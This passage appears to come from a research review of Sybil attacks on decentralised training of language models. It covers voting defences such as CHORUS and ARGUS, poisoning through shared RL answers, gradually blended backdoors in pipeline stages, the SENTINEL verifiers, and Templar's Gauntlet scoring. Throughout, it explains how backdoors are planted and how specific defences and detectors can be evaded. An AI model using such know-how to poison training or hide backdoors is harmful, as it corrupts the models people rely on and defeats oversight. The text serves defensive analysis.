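Biswas and colleagues also ran CHORUS once with two attackers and once with three. The number of honest nodes next to an attacker rose from three with one attacker to six with two and nine with three. CHORUS still caught every poisoned adapter, and attack success stayed below 3%. But the attackers were far enough apart that no honest node had more than one malicious neighbour, and no attacker voted on another's adapter. The runs therefore tested a wider attack but not a more concentrated one, which Sybils could also mount.

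CHORUS assumes that every node, including the attacker, has mostly honest neighbours. The sender's neighbours vote on its adapter, so a Sybil that can choose its links can choose most of its voters. For example, three Sybils could link to each other and to one honest neighbour each. Every victim would then have only one malicious neighbour, as in the experiment. When a victim flags its Sybil's adapter, the other two Sybils report low scores, and the adapter passes the probe test by two votes to one.

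The movability test is harder to overturn because each node makes its own comparison. Biswas and colleagues argue that a malicious receiver therefore can't change any other node's decision. That seems too strong, because a node tests only four of the pooled phrases, the three most frequent and the longest, so false reports might push the real refusal off the list.

ARGUS, the same group's defence for image classifiers, also relies on the sender's other neighbours to confirm a node's suspicion. Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers next to each other on a ring of 16 nodes, so that each attacker had only one honest neighbour and nobody could confirm that neighbour's suspicion. The backdoor's success rate reached 48.5% at these two honest neighbours and averaged 5.7% at the other nodes. In a network with three neighbours per node, the rate was 15.8% at a victim in the same position, since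 it had two honest models instead of one to dilute the effect of the poisoned model.

The damage stayed local because other nodes detected the backdoor in the victims' models. But each additional pair of Sybils could isolate two more nodes in the same way.

Where honest nodes had witnesses, ARGUS kept the backdoor's average success rate at or below 6.5% with one to five attackers among 16 nodes. It did worse in a complete network of eight nodes, four of them malicious. A node there needed three confirmations, a rule meant to prevent false accusations. With so few honest nodes to give them, ARGUS recognised only 16.4% of malicious models, and the backdoor's success rate reached 26%.

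In a network without ARGUS, discarding half of a lone attacker's models still left average attack success at 55%, and discarding three quarters left it at 34%. When the attacker went silent after 100 rounds, attack success fell by only about 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, and it rebounded quickly once the poisoning resumed. Ejecting a Sybil therefore doesn't remove its backdoor, and an attacker who later replaces the lost identity doesn't have to start from scratch.

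### Exchanging answers instead of models

Large models are slow to send over the internet, so some systems exchange something smaller. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a system in which nodes share only the text of their answers, and every node trains on the whole pool. The training method compares each answer with the others to the same question:

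$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If six of twelve answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. This single number applies to every word of the answer. An answer with the right result and something unwanted in the reasoning gets full credit for both.

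Blagoev and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on four nodes, one of them malicious. After about 40 steps, the honest models put a meaningless planted phrase in almost every answer. In other runs they learned a false sum about 90% of the time, and more than half of their programs loaded a software library the attacker chose. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers, which makes a model more expensive to run. These behaviours appear without a trigger, so users would soon notice the phrase but might not notice the library.

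The strength of the attack depends on the malicious share of the answers. Two attackers among eight nodes are no stronger than one among four if all nodes contribute equally, so a Sybil helps the attacker only if the network accepts additional answers from it. If every node answers the same questions, the attack fails when the malicious share is very low, and a few more identities could raise the share above that minimum. If nodes choose their own questions, the attacker writes all the answers to some questions. The false-sum attack then worked almost as well with a lower share, so Sybils add less.

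The paper's two defences check each answer separately, so a large number of Sybils can't outvote them. The first checks whether the shared model could plausibly have produced each word. It stopped the phrase and the library, but not the false sum, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =". The second uses a larger language model as a judge. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but it rejected about a quarter of good honest answers. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself.

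### Splitting the model into stages

In pipeline training, each node holds a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage, and passes its results to the next stage. A node in the middle sees neither the input text nor the model's output. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that such a node can still plant a backdoor.

Researchers split a model with a billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker prepared a harmful version of its layers in advance, then gradually blended it in while the network trained on conversations about finance. The finished model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests, but to only 6% when they contained the trigger. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of dangerous requests with the trigger. The same training erased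 a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once.

Each stage had only one node in this experiment, so no honest copy diluted the attacker's layers. Larger systems usually assign several nodes to each stage and average their parameters. In those systems, each Sybil gives the attacker another chance of being assigned to a given stage, and can increase the attacker's share of the nodes in a stage where it already has one.

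Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, put trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average *m* of the results that pass through it:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, \bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean result of the stage's nodes at step *t*, and β is 0.9. It measures how far each node's result is from this average in four different ways and bans nodes that repeatedly exceed the limit. In a test with 16 stages of eight nodes, three of them malicious in every stage, SENTINEL caught 92% of the attackers. About one in six of the nodes it identified as malicious was honest. The final loss was 3.831, against 3.821 without an attack.

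SENTINEL requires an honest majority in every stage, so it matters how nodes get their places. If the network assigns them at random to *p* stages of *d* nodes, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that all stages have an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious nodes is at most

$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

For 16 stages of 100 nodes and ε = 1%, the formula allows 492 malicious nodes, or 31% of the network. For the experiment's stages of eight nodes, it gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. If a quarter of the experiment's 128 nodes were malicious and were placed at random, the chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority would be above 80%. The experiment avoided this by giving every stage the same number of attackers.

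Sybils also share one owner, who can coordinate them. SENTINEL still worked when up to 60% of the attackers acted together, but above that share it flagged many more honest nodes. It is designed for attacks that disrupt training. A backdoor introduced gradually, as in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, might shift the running average and so escape detection.

### INTELLECT-2: strangers write, trusted machines train

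Some groups have trained language models with volunteers or paid strangers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), by Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect, describes a two-week effort to improve a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Outsiders contributed only answers to mathematics and programming problems. The company's trusted machines checked the answers and did the training, so a Sybil could not submit a poisoned model.

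A contributor installs the company's software, which checks the machine's hardware and registers it on a public ledger. A central program then invites it to take part. The procedure as described includes no fee or vetting of the owner, so someone who wants another identity mainly needs another suitable machine, or software that can pass for one.

The validators check several things:

- **The model.** Contributors submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for each answer. A validator can recompute it up to 100 times faster than the contributor wrote the answer, and it checks only a random sample.
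- **The choice of words.** Improbable words may reveal that a smaller, cheaper model wrote the text.
- **The ending.** Contributors might cut answers short to save computing time, so an answer must end where the model would plausibly have stopped.
- **The problem.** A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions selects the problem, so that nobody can pick easy ones.

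A participant that fails a check is penalised and removed. Most of these checks target people who want to be paid for less work. They also restrict poisoning, but a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed a text, so it can be correct even if a person has edited the text. The check on word choice has to catch the edit, and a similar test by Blagoev and colleagues missed the false sum. An attacker with additional addresses would also have more problems to choose from and could answer only those that suited its purpose.

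### Templar and Covenant-72B: anyone may send updates

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays contributors to machine-learning projects in its own cryptocurrency. One of these projects, Templar, let anyone send updates to a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, without approval or identification. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, call it the first truly permissionless run of this kind. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, tests how much an update improves the shared model on a random sample *D* of text:

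$$\text{score} = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\Delta, D)$$

where *L* is the loss, Δ the participant's update and β a small step size. The evaluator, called a validator, compares five participants per round and gradually builds up a ranking.

Lidin and colleagues warn that someone could register several times and send the same update under each identity. Gauntlet therefore assigns every identity its own text to train on. An honest update should reduce the loss more on that text than on other text. A copied update shows no such difference, so its score drifts towards zero.

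Gauntlet also makes pay proportional to the square of the score, measured from the lowest score, to make one strong identity earn more than several weak ones. Whether this works depends on how scores grow with computing power. Suppose someone owns ten graphics processors and can run them as one participant or as ten. Running them as one earns more only if the combined score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times the score of a single processor. If ten processors only triple the score, the ten identities together earn 10 units of pay, while the single participant earns 9.

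A poisoner has a different incentive, because it wants influence and may not care about pay. Gauntlet gives the 15 highest-ranked participants equal weight in the shared update and everyone else none. Each identity in the top 15 therefore has a fifteenth of the total weight, and a poisoner gains influence by splitting into several identities as long as they all stay in the top 15. Gauntlet also scales all the updates to the same length and keeps only the direction in which each parameter moves. This prevents one participant from dominating by sending an enormous update, but eight participants that push the same way could probably decide most of the changes.

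These eight would have to keep improving the model on ordinary text to stay in the top 15. This rules out crude sabotage but not a backdoor, because a backdoored model can still perform well on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring system could still miss malicious behaviour.

Participants can also gain influence through money. Validators must put down a deposit, or stake, and in Templar's run the validator with the largest stake published the list of the top 15 and the reference copies of the model. Whoever controlled that account could have influenced the run without using any Sybils.

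*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large, again with open participation and participants coming and going. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

Rewards can distort behaviour even when nobody poisons the training, as happened in an older Bittensor project. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that each contributor to that project trained a complete model and the whole reward went to the best one, which encouraged people to hoard their models. Their new design splits one model into pipeline stages among the contributors. This gives contributors a reason to cooperate, but it also lets strangers run the middle stages of the model, the position that Ersoy and colleagues' attacker exploited.

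Bittensor's records are public, and *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examines nearly two years of stakes and rewards across all its active projects. But the records list accounts, and contributors can be anonymous according to the network's founding document, so ten medium-sized accounts may have one owner. Concentration measured by account is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher.

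### Cheating for pay and poisoning

Participants can collect rewards for work they haven't done by copying an update, registering twice or running a model that needs less compute. Registering twice is Sybil behaviour, but a participant who does it only for the reward isn't trying to influence what the model learns, and would prefer the model to turn out well if the reward depends on that. A poisoner may do all the work honestly except on a few examples, so checks that catch free riders can give a poisoner a high score.

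None of the cheating described here is a documented case of Sybils poisoning a deployed model. Some kinds of paid system that Sybils could target have also been scarce. In 2025, Blagoev and Ersoy of the decentralised-training company Gensyn knew of no active system that paid contributors to do reinforcement learning by exchanging answers.

The lack of a documented case is good evidence against crude sabotage, which would have made Templar's model or Covenant-72B perform badly. Both turned out competitive. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors, because published detection methods can miss them. Biswas and colleagues trained an adapter whose backdoor worked every time, then applied a published method that reconstructs triggers from a model's output. The trigger did not appear once in 586,120 characters. A second published method, which inspects the adapter's parameters, missed all 22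 poisoned adapters from an attacker that averaged with its neighbours like an honest node.

There have also been few large open runs, so a record without attacks would not rule out a high attack rate. Even if every attack came to light, five runs in a row would go unattacked about one time in twenty if each had a 45% chance of being attacked.

Investigators who found a backdoor would then have to show that several anonymous accounts belonged to the same person. Templar's design helps because participants publish their updates in cloud storage with reliable time stamps. If somebody keeps those files, researchers can later search them for accounts with suspiciously similar updates, much as FoolsGold does during training.
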